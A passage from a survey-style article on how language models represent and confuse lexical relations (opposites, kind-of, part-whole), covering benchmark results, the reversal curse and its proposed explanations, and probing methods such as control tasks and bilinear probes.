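| Distinguishability, out of 30 | 21.3 | 12.3 |

Cao and colleagues read the last row as the number of pairs of relations that people and models can tell apart. The row is a sum of partial scores, so an average per pair is easier to interpret. People averaged 0.71, the best model (the larger Llama) averaged 0.41, and the smaller BERT averaged 0.25. Prototypicality has no human score because people's answers are the standard. The best models reached about 0.40 for opposites and stayed below 0.30 for the other relations.

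The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models. People were told to answer with nouns, but the models could predict any word, and the top answers of the two Llama models sometimes included "in" and "but". The human scores also come from the pooled answers of four people, which are probably better than one person's. These differences exaggerate the gap, but they can't easily explain why it was so much smaller for the symmetry of opposites than for most other things tested.

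Performance also depended on the direction of the relation. The best Llama model beat the best of the much smaller BERT and RoBERTa models at naming the whole for a part and the broader term for a narrower one, but did worse at the inverse tasks of naming a part or a narrower term. Cao and colleagues connect this with reversal failure, in which a model learns a fact in one order only. Another possible cause is that BERT and RoBERTa fill a blank marked as a single word, whereas Llama could continue "a building has a" with "large" and produce the noun later.

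### The bias towards opposites

BERT and RoBERTa tended to produce opposites whichever relation the sentence named. Given "an answer is similar to a", people wrote "response", "reply" and "solution", but five of the six models ranked "question" first. The Llama models had this bias mainly with synonyms. They had more trouble distinguishing kind-of from its inverse, with a distinguishability score below 0.20. This means they often got the type of relation right but not its direction.

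Cao and colleagues suspect that opposites stand out because they often occur together in phrases like "day or night", which fits the very high co-occurrence counts described earlier. They found only negligible correlations between word frequency and model performance, but they measured the frequency of single words, not of pairs. If their explanation is right, this is the kind of error that the approximation view predicts. "Similar to" should rule out "question", but the association between the two words was strong enough to override it.

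### A relation defined backwards

An older test examined whether a model would follow an unusual definition of a relation. Qi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations*, used 1,240 triples and 17 relations, some lexical, such as has-part, and some between named entities, such as owned-by. A typical prompt defined "(x, has part, y)" as meaning that y has a part called x, the reverse of its usual meaning. The model then had to choose whether the "?" in "(?, has part, hilt)" stood for a thing that has a hilt or a thing that is part of a hilt. Under the reversed definition, the second answer is correct.

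GPT-4 was right 98.7% of the time with the normal definition and 22.7% of the time with the reversed one. With the reversed definition, its accuracy was only 16.4% when the correct option used different words from the definition. Guessing would give 50%. A companion task gave the model a sentence and asked for the matching triple. There, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 17.1% when the definition was reversed. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones.

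GPT-4 chose the ordinary reading of "has part" more than three quarters of the time, against its instructions. A model that couldn't tell the two directions apart should score about 50% with either definition, so GPT-4 seems to have had a firm representation of the direction and failed to set it aside. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still cites these results as evidence of a weakness with inverse relations.

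Qi and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on a sample of 328 triples with the names of the relations replaced by "relation R", so that it had no familiar meaning to override. GPT-4 scored 98.5% with the normal definition and 56.1% with the reversed one. The familiar names therefore explain the scores far below chance, but even without them GPT-4 had trouble keeping track of which term was which.

Three worked examples alone barely changed GPT-4's results. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the examples and a warning about the order of the terms to the prompt raised accuracy on the hardest version of the hilt task from 16.4% to 93.0%. On the companion task, accuracy rose from 17.1% to only 52.7%, which is about chance.

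Efeoglu and Paschke (2026), in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, followed this up with five newer but small open models, none with more than about 8 billion parameters. They used 5,457 sentences, each mentioning two named entities, and asked for the relation from one entity to the other and then in the reverse direction. The models chose from the correct relation, its inverse and an unrelated one, and answered without reasoning.

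On sentences from one dataset, the models averaged 35 points out of 100 in one direction and 54 in the other. On the other dataset, they averaged 56 and 55, and Efeoglu and Paschke found no significant effect of direction unless they masked the names. But for a given model and relation, the two directions differed by 43 points on average. These differences cancelled out in the overall averages because some favoured one direction and some the other.

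The questions may also measure direction poorly. In a published example, the sentence mentions Niels Bohr and his son Aage, and the question asks for the relation "from Aage to Niels Bohr". The answer key has "child", because Aage is the child, but "father" is just as reasonable, because Niels Bohr is Aage's father. Some prompts define "child" as a relation in which the subject has the object as a child, which makes "father" the only correct answer. If other questions share this problem, a model would lose points for applying the definitions correctly.

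### Definitions in place of words

Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka used definitions in their test both to remove co-occurrence cues and to avoid ambiguous words. A definition makes clear which sense of a word is meant. For example, "night" and "day" are opposites if "day" means the time from sunrise to sunset, but a night is part of a day if "day" means 24 hours.

They took 3,069 pairs of word senses from WordNet and similar databases for other languages: 2,332 kind-of pairs, 659 part-whole pairs and 78 pairs of opposites. Each sense had a definition in English, Greek, Romanian, Turkish and Japanese, so every pair could appear in 25 language combinations, such as an English definition followed by a Turkish one. They removed any pair in which a definition in any language contained a word for the sense it defined.

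Of the 17 models, 15 were open and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. For each pair of definitions, a model had to choose whether the second described something broader than the first, something narrower, its opposite, a whole containing it or a part of it. It then got the same two definitions in the other order. A pair counted as correct only if the model answered correctly in both orders.

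For each relation, Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka computed an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a model's assignments of a relation that are correct. Recall is the share of the pairs with that relation that the model found. The F1 score is low if either is low, so a model can't do well by assigning the same relation to every pair. The overall score is the average over the three relations. The table gives the results for four of the stronger models without worked examples in the prompt. The last column gives the overall score when the prompt included five examples.

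| | Opposites | Kind-of | Part-whole | Overall | Overall with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Random baseline | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.09 | |
| Trained classifier | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.35 | |

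No model reached an overall score of 0.5, with or without examples. Examples significantly improved eight of the 17 models but made GPT-5.6 Luna much worse. Larger models did not reliably beat smaller ones from the same family.

### One pair, four outcomes

Suppose one definition describes a robin as a small songbird with a red breast, and the other describes birds in general. The correct answer is "broader" when the robin comes first and "narrower" when the bird comes first. A model's answers to the two orders can combine in four ways. The table gives an example of each combination and how often it occurred for each relation, averaged over all the models when they were given no worked examples.

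| Outcome | Example: robin first, then bird first | Kind-of | Part-whole | Opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in both orders | Broader, narrower | 22% | 3% | 50% |
| Correct in one order only | Broader, broader | 39% | 18% | 21% |
| Consistent but wrong | Narrower, broader | 13% | 27% | 1% |
| Wrong and inconsistent | Opposite, part | 27% | 52% | 28% |

The model in the third row of examples reverses the roles, but its answers are consistent with each other. A model could also be consistent and wrong by labeling the robin and the bird as opposites in both orders.

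With kind-of pairs, models were most often right in only one order. In 68% of these cases without examples, and 74% with them, they gave the same label in both orders, which is like saying that a robin is a kind of bird and a bird is a kind of robin. Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka point out that models often change their answers when the order of a prompt changes, but this can't explain answers that stay the same when they should change. They suggest that the models have limited knowledge of direction. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* also found that hidden states capture direction poorly.

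A preference for one answer could produce the same pattern. A model that always answered "narrower" would give the same label in both orders of every kind-of pair, and so be right in exactly one, regardless of what it had learned about the words. Several models came close to this. "Narrower" would make up about 38% of a perfect model's answers, but it made up 83% of answers from the 22-billion-parameter EuroLLM and 90% of valid answers from Marco-Mini. The two OpenAI models had no such preference, at 40% each, so the 68% figure may have little bearing on them.

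The averages also contain some evidence that models distinguish the direction of the relation. A model that detected the relation but assigned its direction at random would get the roles right and reversed equally often. Models got the roles right in both orders for 22% of kind-of pairs and consistently reversed them for roughly 4%, which is about a third of the consistent but wrong answers to these pairs.

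Models made a different error on part-whole pairs, mostly getting the type of relation wrong. Of their consistent but wrong answers, 59% treated the part as a kind of the whole, as if a wheel were a kind of car, while only 15% treated the whole as a kind of the part. The models therefore seem to have identified which thing included the other, but not the type of inclusion. Both relations involve inclusion, and people can call a table either a kind of furniture or part of the furniture.

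The bias towards opposites appeared here too. More than half of the consistent but wrong answers to kind-of pairs were "opposite". Because the words were absent, Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka doubt that co-occurrence is the main cause this time. They suggest that opposites are alike in most ways and differ in one, and that a model that detects only a similarity and a difference will answer "opposite". A tendency to answer "opposite" whatever the pair may again be part of the reason. EuroMoE, a small model, gave that answer 93% of the time. Because opposite-of is symmetric, answering this way gets nearly all the real opposites right in both orders, which also inflates the 50% in the table.

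### Reasons for the low scores

Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka switched reasoning off for every model, partly because some models couldn't reason and partly to measure knowledge of relations separately from reasoning. Some models also often failed to answer with a single digit, as the format required. Without examples, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 did so only 19% of the time, and Marco-Nano almost never did. Any other answer counted as wrong, so these models' scores mostly reflect their failure to follow the format.

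GPT-5.6 Luna did follow the format, but it scored 0.01 on part-whole pairs because it chose "whole" or "part" in only about 2% of its answers, when one of these was correct about 21% of the time. Plain wording might help Luna, since the prompt used the technical terms "holonym" and "meronym". Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka found no significant difference when they used plain descriptions instead, but they tested this only on the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4.

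There is no human score to compare with. People who can read both Greek and Japanese definitions are hard to find, but a comparison on the English pairs alone would have been easier and still informative. Cao, Yamada and colleagues found that for relations other than opposites, people's top answers matched the key only 54% to 75% of the time when they could see the words. Their task was different, but their result suggests that the ceiling is well below 100%.

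The trained classifier partly makes up for this. It is a small network that uses numerical summaries of the definitions, and it beat most of the language models overall and all of them on part-whole pairs. Its training data never included the same pair in both orders, and none of the test definitions appeared in that data. The definitions must therefore contain enough information to do better than the language models did. But the classifier could learn how WordNet applies each label from thousands of labelled examples, while the language models had five at most. In *SenseRel*, Cassotti, Baes and colleagues (2026) similarly found that a RoBERTa model trained on the task classified relations between the senses of a single word better than the other models they compared, which included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek. These results show that training on a task helps, but they do not show that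 the other models lack knowledge of the relations.

### What each view can draw from the definitions test

The best evidence for the approximation view is how low the scores were once the words were removed. If models normally choose a relation from how often two words occur together and in what phrases, they should do badly when neither word is present. The same models can write that a wheel is part of a car, yet they scored nearly zero on part-whole pairs, which is especially hard to reconcile with a general state for "part of" that helps to produce the answer.

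A defender of the representation view can point to kind-of pairs, where the strongest models scored around 0.7 even though both orders had to be right. Their performance also varied little across the 25 language combinations, as one would expect if they related the concepts and not the wording. But although the prompt leaves out the words themselves, a model may be able to work out that a small songbird with a red breast is a robin and then rely on what it knows about the word.

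The partial-competence view fits the whole pattern most easily. The stronger models captured much of kind-of, including its direction, but hardly any of them recognised part-whole pairs under these conditions. The test doesn't show whether they lacked the part-whole relation or had it and failed to use it in a one-digit answer. GPT-4's jump from 16.4% to 93.0% on reversed definitions shows how much a failure of the second kind can lower a score. If GPT-5.6 Luna recognised the part-whole relation between wheels and cars from their definitions after a few sentences of reasoning, its score of 0.01 would reflect the demand for a quick answer rather than a lack of information in the model.

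## Facts learned in one direction only

In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but it didn't name Cruise when asked for Pfeiffer's son. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) suspected that models in general, when trained on a fact in one order, often can't answer the question in the other order. This failure seems to show that the model never learned the relation, since anyone who understands what a mother is can reverse the fact. Almost all the evidence concerns facts about named entities, real or invented.

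### Invented celebrities and real parents

Berglund and colleagues first used facts that no model could have seen. They had GPT-4 write names and descriptions and paired them at random, so that Daphne Barrington became the director of "A Journey Through Time". Thirty facts always appeared with the name first and thirty with the description first, each in 30 wordings. Another thirty appeared in both orders, to give the models a chance to learn that such statements can be turned around. After further training on these sentences, the largest GPT-3 model answered new questions as follows:

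| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the other order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

(The 50% is partly due to scoring, because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.) In 12 training runs with models of four sizes, the probability of the correct name in response to a reversed question never differed significantly from that of a random name in the set. Neither more facts nor more paraphrases helped.

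When the statement was in the prompt, after three worked examples, the same models reversed between 97% and 100% of the facts. Weaker models without worked examples can fail even when the statement is in the prompt. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025), in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, gave models prompts such as "The son of Michael is John. The father of John is". GPT-2 tended to prefer "John", while Mistral 7B preferred "Michael".

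Borazjanizadeh and McClelland attribute reversal failure to reliance on surface co-occurrence. This explanation works only if the co-occurrence is ordered, because a model with only unordered counts would identify Barrington from her film as easily as the film from Barrington. Reversal failure is therefore evidence, at least for these facts, against the simplest version of the approximation view, in which models rely only on unordered co-occurrence.

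Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It did so 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 child-parent pairs. When they gave it the parent's name and allowed ten attempts, it named the child at least once for 33% of the pairs. That figure should be compared with 100%, not 79%, because the pairs include only parents GPT-4 had already named correctly. But selecting pairs this way exaggerates the gap between the two directions. GPT-4 may also have been trained to withhold information about private individuals, though Llama models without such training showed a similar gap.

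Berglund and colleagues call this result tentative because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data. Text about Tom Cruise probably mentions his mother far more often than text about his mother mentions him. *Distilling Directional Verification* (Seo and Lim, 2026) supports this explanation with results from four newer open models. The models did better in the opposite direction when the notable person was the parent instead of the child, so the parent relation itself doesn't favour one direction.

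### Asking for the inverse relation

Testing for reversal failure requires a question about the inverse relation. If Alice's mother is Beth, the question is "Who is Beth's child?" Swapping the names instead gives "Beth's mother is Alice", which is false, so a model is right to reject it. The usual shorthand, that a model learns "A is B" but not "B is A", obscures this difference because "is" there expresses identity, which is symmetric. Efeoglu and Paschke likewise warn against confusing inverse relations with symmetric ones. The inverse question may also have several correct answers, since Beth may have other children, which is why Berglund and colleagues allowed GPT-4 ten attempts.

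The reversal test thus differs from Proietti and Lenci's part-of test, in which a model had to reject "a car is part of a wheel". A model with only an unordered association between two words could pass the reversal test but would fail theirs, while a model with only a one-way association from part to whole could do the opposite.

### What one training step changes

Training a model on "Alice's mother is Beth" makes "Beth" more probable after "Alice's mother is". The training step doesn't require the model to predict "Alice" from "Beth", so what the model recalls when given "Beth" stays the same. Berglund and colleagues call such an update myopic because it depends only on the current prediction, even though it would make sense to store the fact under both names.

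Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove a version of this for a transformer with one layer. Their model gives equal attention to the subject s and the relation r, and a single matrix W holds everything it learns. The score of a possible answer x is

score(x) = ½ W(x, s) + ½ W(x, r)

where W(x, s) is how strongly the subject supports that answer. With children and mothers as the entities, the part of the matrix that links them has four blocks:

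| | Subject is a child | Subject is a mother |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is a child | Child to itself | Reverse facts |
| Answer is a mother | Forward facts | Mother to herself |

Training on facts like "Alice's mother is Beth" produces nonzero values in the forward block. Ma and colleagues prove that the reverse block stays at zero, so the model gives every child the same score when asked who Beth's child is. At best, it can narrow the answer to the set of children, but it can't pick out the right one.

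The proof relies on a known tendency of gradient descent, the usual training method. Among the matrices that fit the data, it tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values and roughly measures its complexity. A stripped-down case with one child and one mother, ignoring the relation and all other names, shows the effect. Let the forward entry be 1 and the reverse entry be x, somewhere between 0 and 1. If the other two entries are 0, then

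nuclear norm = 1 + x

which is smallest when x = 0. The reverse fact would only make the matrix more complex, so the model doesn't store it.

The proposed remedy, the identity bridge, adds statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice". They contain no information about who is whose mother, but they force the other two entries to be positive. If both are 1, then

nuclear norm = √(4 + (1 − x)²)

which is smallest when x = 1. Storing the reverse fact now makes the matrix simpler. In their full model, Ma and colleagues prove that the correct child then outscores every other name.

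The remedy worked less well in a real model. Ma and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 invented couples. Plain identity statements did not help. The researchers had to rephrase them as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeat each forward fact six times, which raised accuracy on reversed questions from about 0% to about 50%. The model also learned a shortcut of copying the name in the question, such as answering "Bob" when asked for Bob's wife. Accuracy was nearly 100% when single-token numbers were used as names, but only 10% for three-token names.

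The theorem explains why a fact can be missing in one direction, but not how a model learns that two relations are inverses. It assumes they are inverses by making the vector for "child" the exact opposite of the vector for "mother".

Earlier remedies added training in the missing direction. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once with the word order reversed but names left intact. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%.

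### Order or meaning

The usual reversal question both switches the order of the names and replaces the relation with its inverse. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated these changes in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*. They trained small models from scratch on text about invented people. Most of the text stated relations in both directions, such as "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A", so that a model could learn how the two relations correspond. For 500 test samples, the text gave only one direction. They then trained the models to answer questions, none of which were about the test samples.

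| Question after "A is the father of B" | Inverse relation? | New order? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is the father of whom? | No | No | High |
| Who is the son of A? | Yes | No | Above 95% at best |
| Who is the father of B? | No | Yes | Far lower |
| B is the son of whom? | Yes | Yes | Far lower |

The models could answer "Who is the son of A?", which gives A and asks for B, the same order as in the training sentence. They did badly on "Who is the father of B?", which reverses that order but uses the same relation word as the training sentence. Accuracy therefore depended on the order of the names, not on whether the question used the inverse relation. Reversing the order lowered accuracy about as much for symmetric relations such as "friend" as for father and son, although "friend" has no separate inverse to learn. The gap almost disappeared for people's jobs, which the text stated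 in both orders.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reversal failure comes from left-to-right order and not from a failure to learn inversion. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain because a model might answer "Who is the son of A?" without representing what "son" means. The people in each fact seem to have been drawn at random from up to a million possible names, so few would have had several relatives for the model to confuse. A one-way association from A to B would then be enough to answer the question.

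Better evidence comes from prompts with new names, such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of". With enough training text, the models completed more than 95% of these correctly, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that shallow matching might be enough here too. With two names in the prompt, a model can answer correctly by giving the one missing from the second sentence.

### One entry or two

If two-way training removes the failure, the model might have merged the two directions into one fact or simply learned a second fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared these possibilities. They trained some models to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. They trained others, which read from left to right, on passages that appeared first with words hidden and then in full. Both methods worked to some extent where ordinary next-word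 prediction scored near 0%:

| Test | Filling in blanks | Hidden words, then full text | First entity never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sequences | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense things | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows results for models that never had to predict the first entity in the statement. These models failed completely at reversal, so the methods seem to work by training the model on something very close to the reversed question.

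Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal states just before they answered. If a model stored a fact once, its states for the two directions should be closer than its states for unrelated facts, but they were not especially close. A linear classifier also couldn't distinguish between the step from a fact to its reverse and steps to other facts, which were unrelated facts in one type of model and mainly facts about the same entity in the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues infer that the models stored two entries for each fact, though they note that a nonlinear link between them could exist.

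This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The model uses one state to predict a film and the other to predict its director, so the states could be far apart even if both drew on the same stored fact.

Seo and Lim provide evidence that avoids this problem, because it comes from the probabilities of the names. In any single probability distribution over parents and children,

P(parent | child) / P(parent) = P(child | parent) / P(child)

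Both sides equal the ratio inside pointwise mutual information. We can therefore score each possible child of a given parent in two ways, by the probability of the parent's name after the child's or of the child's name after the parent's. If a model's answers came from one consistent distribution, both methods should rank the children identically after adjusting for how common the names are.

Seo and Lim gave four open models lists of 64 names that included the correct child. On average, scoring from child to parent ranked the right child first for 87.9% of the parents, while scoring from parent to child did so for 73.4%. When the wrong names resembled the right one, the figures were 71.3% and 55.9%. The models could rarely name the child when asked directly, so much of the knowledge that seemed missing was present but hard to retrieve. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and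 enables consistent model editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar result from *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), which found that models can do well on multiple-choice questions about facts they can't reverse unaided. A model that reasons before answering might get around the failure by thinking of candidates and checking each one.

Models need not store the two directions of a fact as separate entries, however. Kim and colleagues trained 27 models from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented families, leaving out who was whose father or mother for half of the families. Every model learned the training facts perfectly. Those trained with little weight decay, a penalty on large weights, could not infer the missing facts. With more weight decay, some models still failed, but others got nearly all of the missing facts right.

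In a model that succeeded, Kim and colleagues found that one matrix per relation could link the states for two people:

score(subject, relation, object) = sᵀ M o

Here s and o are the two people's vectors and M is the matrix for the relation. Transposing M gives the inverse relation, so a single matrix for "husband" also identifies wives. They found no such structure in a model that failed. When they edited a fact in the successful model, the reverse fact changed too.

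These families were easier than real ones because all ten members shared a middle and last name, which narrowed the possible answers. Still, the experiment shows that a left-to-right model can learn to reverse facts, and that two models with perfect recall of the same text may store it very differently.

### Names as the obstacle

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suspect another cause, which is that models fail to match two representations of the same entity. To reverse "Alice's mother is Beth", a model has to connect Beth as an answer, which it represents in its upper layers, with Beth as the subject of a new question, which it represents in its lower layers. Wang and Sun relate this to the binding problem, a long-standing question in cognitive science about how a brain or network joins scattered information into one concept.

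They also suspect that similar names interfere with each other. When a model learns about two people at once, the vector for the first changes by

Δa = −η (‖α‖² gₐ + (α·β) g_b)

where η is the size of the step, α and β are the activations that the two names produce, and gₐ and g_b are the gradients for the two people. If the names produce overlapping activations, α·β is not zero, and what the model learns about one person also shifts its representation of the other.

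To test this, Wang and Sun gave each entity its own single vector instead of a name. After training on many facts in both directions, ordinary left-to-right transformers learned to reverse other facts that they had been trained on in only one direction. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.98. When the entities had two-token names, with each token shared by ten entities, accuracy was 0.0%.

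Training a model to predict the entity's internal vector rather than its name restored some of the ability to recall facts in reverse, but performance fell again with deeper networks and more widely shared names. A memory layer that keeps names apart helped a great deal when combined with this training method, but not in a standard transformer. Wang and Sun acknowledge that these designs require knowing in advance where the network represents each entity, and that each name must belong to exactly one entity.

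### Masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion models learn to restore hidden words anywhere in a text. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out that this doesn't guarantee immunity to reversal failure. Hiding "Alice" in "Alice's child is Bob" trains the model to recover "Alice" when "Bob" is to the right of the gap. In "Bob's parent is", "Bob" is to the left of the gap, and the training objective doesn't explain why learning the first case should help with the second.

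Their explanation, for a model with one layer, is that the support "Bob" gives to "Alice" is a product:

support = α × Y(Alice, Bob)

Y is the stored link between the two names and does not depend on their positions. The attention weight α does depend on position, but under certain assumptions the attention scores that determine it are positively correlated between the two orders. Training on one order strengthens Y, which the model can then use to answer the reversed question. In tests with one-layer models, the diffusion version answered between 34% and 56% of reversed questions correctly, depending on sequence length, while a left-to-right version answered none. Changing how the diffusion model encoded position moved its accuracy on the shortest sequences from 11.5% to 99.8%, consistent with the theory. In LLaDA, a large diffusion model, training on one order also raised the probability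 of the correct reversed answer.

But Y has no relation type. The one-layer tests used pairs of lowercase and uppercase letters with no relation word between them, so the model needed only an association. Jeon and colleagues say their analysis doesn't cover how models learn what an inverse means, or when they wrongly reverse facts. A model could therefore pass a reversal test for the wrong reason and also accept that Beth's mother is Alice.

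Diffusion models don't always pass either. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that the failure persists in some form even when a model can read in both directions. In Seo and Lim's experiments, small models trained without any answers from parent to child, including models trained to restore words in any order, scored below 3% on parent-to-child questions.

### Where the predictions differ

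The explanations overlap, but they make different predictions about what should remove the failure and what should happen when someone edits a fact afterwards.

| Explanation | What should remove the failure | Effect of editing one direction afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right order | Text in both orders, or training in any order | No clear prediction |
| Separate entries | Practice at predicting the first entity from the second | The other direction stays the same |
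| Binding | Consistent and distinct representations of entities, even with left-to-right training | The other direction changes too |
| Shared storage in diffusion models | Restoring hidden words, with links that don't depend on position | The other direction changes at least partly |

Left-to-right order explains why the failure is the default, but it can't be the whole explanation. Wang and Sun, Ma and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues all got left-to-right models to reverse facts that the training text gave in only one direction. The near-perfect score for one-token names and the poor score for longer ones fit the binding explanation well. The results from Zhu and colleagues don't rule out that explanation, because their invented people had three-part names built from just 300 tokens, so a great many names overlapped. Repeating their study with one-token names would be a good test, since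 the gap should remain if order alone is responsible.

The editing test would show whether two-way training produces one entry for a fact or a separate entry for each direction. Kim and colleagues' successful model behaved as if it had a single entry, but they did not train it with the methods that Coda-Forno and colleagues studied. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* describes how, in ordinary models, an edit can change the forward answer but not the reverse one.

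Reversal failure is therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't learned a relation such as mother-of. The models that couldn't name Daphne Barrington when given her film could reverse the same kind of fact when it appeared in a prompt. The failure is much better evidence about individual facts, which a model can store under one name and not the other. By Harding's criteria, one could say the model has the information but can use it for only some questions.

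Reversal failure should be much weaker for ordinary words, because text contains both "the wheel of the car" and "the car's wheel", and training on both orders largely removes the failure. It therefore can't easily explain why models accepted that a car is part of a wheel, or why they gave kind-of pairs the same label in both orders.

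## What probes recover from hidden states

Reversal failure shows that a model can hold information it can't produce on request, so wrong answers are weak evidence about what its hidden states contain. Probes examine those states directly. Most relation probes concern lexical relations, such as the one between "robin" and "bird", and their results differ widely, even for the same model.

### Memorising the labels

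A relation probe is a small classifier that predicts how two words are related from a model's hidden states. To train one, a researcher takes word pairs whose relations are recorded in WordNet or a similar source, runs the model on text that contains them, and saves the hidden states. The researcher then trains the probe on some of the pairs and tests it on the others, without changing the model's weights.

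Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe's score means little without a comparison, and that probes recover a good deal even from a network with random weights. Such a network still turns each word into a distinct vector, so a flexible classifier can memorise each word's label.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this memorisation. Their probes labelled the part of speech of each word in a sentence, using hidden states from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can get such labels right only by memorising them. They then computed

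selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

which is still the definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The second probe's success is poor evidence about ELMo, because it did nearly as well on labels that mean nothing.

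Testing on new items also reveals some memorisation. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 of 1,272 probes fitted their training data almost perfectly on tasks such as naming a country's capital. On new items, 165 of these ranked the correct answer in their top ten at least half the time, while the other 426 did so less than a tenth of the time.

Hewitt and Liang note that a probe cannot learn the random label of a word that is absent from its training data. A thorough test for relations therefore excludes every word used in training. The probe can still exploit how common each label is, which researchers can measure by training a second probe on random vectors instead of hidden states.

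### Learning the words instead of the relation

In 2015, Levy and colleagues described another way for a classifier to succeed without learning the relation. In this form of lexical leakage, the classifier learns that some words, such as "animal", are typical broad terms. It can then accept "robin" and "animal" as a kind-of pair without comparing the two words, but it will also accept "table" and "animal".

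*On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* (Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues, 2020) measured how familiar words affect a probe of BERT. The word pairs came from nine broad terms, including "bird", "insect", "vehicle" and "building", and narrower terms under them. The false pairs were hard because they matched a word with a neighbouring category, such as "skyscraper" with "vehicle". The narrower terms in the test were always new to the probe, while the broad terms were new in one version and familiar in the other.

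| Input to the probe | Broad terms familiar | Broad terms new |
|---|---|---|
| BERT states for both words | 92.8% | 58.5% |
| Static word vectors for both words | 62.5% | 58.2% |
| BERT state for the broad term only | 48.4% | 47.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. With new broad terms, BERT's hidden states were hardly more useful than static vectors, which give a word the same numbers in every sentence. A researcher who tested only familiar terms would have concluded that BERT had nearly mastered the relation.

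The broad term alone was no help (last row), so the probe wasn't just accepting typical broad terms. It more likely learned what the hidden states of birds and of vehicles look like. That would let it sort a new bird correctly, but learning nine separate categories is not the same as learning the general relation "kind of".

The probe also had to learn a general relation from fewer than nine broad terms, so some of the drop may reflect a shortage of examples. But Ravichander and colleagues also tested BERT without a probe, by having it complete sentences with one of the nine categories. It was right for 67.5% of sentences like "A robin is a" and 44.1% of the plural versions, but it got both right for only 36.6% of the words. Its errors included "cars are trees". BERT did better, at 78.3%, when Wikipedia contained the exact phrase linking the two words, such as "a robin is a bird". These results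 fit the approximation view well, at least for a small model from 2018.

### The bilinear probe

A probe for relations has to combine two vectors. The simplest method is to join them end to end and learn a weight for each number, which gives

score(w, v) = a · e_w + b · e_v

where e_w and e_v are the vectors for the two words, and a and b are the weights. This can't work for a relation like part-of. Whatever the weights are,

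score(wheel, car) + score(bark, tree) = score(wheel, tree) + score(bark, car)

because both sides add up the same four terms. If the probe accepts both true pairs by giving them scores above zero, at least one of the false pairs must also score above zero. Such a probe can judge how much "wheel" resembles a part and "car" a whole, but it can't check whether they belong together. (Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem by also giving their probe the products of the two words' numbers and adding a hidden layer.)

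A bilinear probe multiplies the two vectors through a matrix:

score = e_wᵀ W_r e_v

The probe learns one matrix W_r for each relation r and chooses the relation with the highest score. For a first word with vector e_w, the score for r measures how far the second word's vector extends in the direction W_rᵀ e_w. With "wheel" as the first word and part-of as the relation, the probe therefore tests whether the vectors for things that a wheel is part of lie on one side of a flat boundary. This boundary is different for each first word.

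Whether such a probe can detect direction depends on the matrix. Suppose that the vector for "wheel" is (2, 1) and the vector for "car" is (1, 3), and compare two matrices:

| Matrix, row by row | Score for wheel, car | Score for car, wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric: (0, 1), (1, 0) | 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 | 1 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 7 |
| Asymmetric: (0, 1), (0, 0) | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × 1 = 1 |

The symmetric matrix gives the same score in both orders, and this holds for any vectors. A score is a single number, so transposing it changes nothing:

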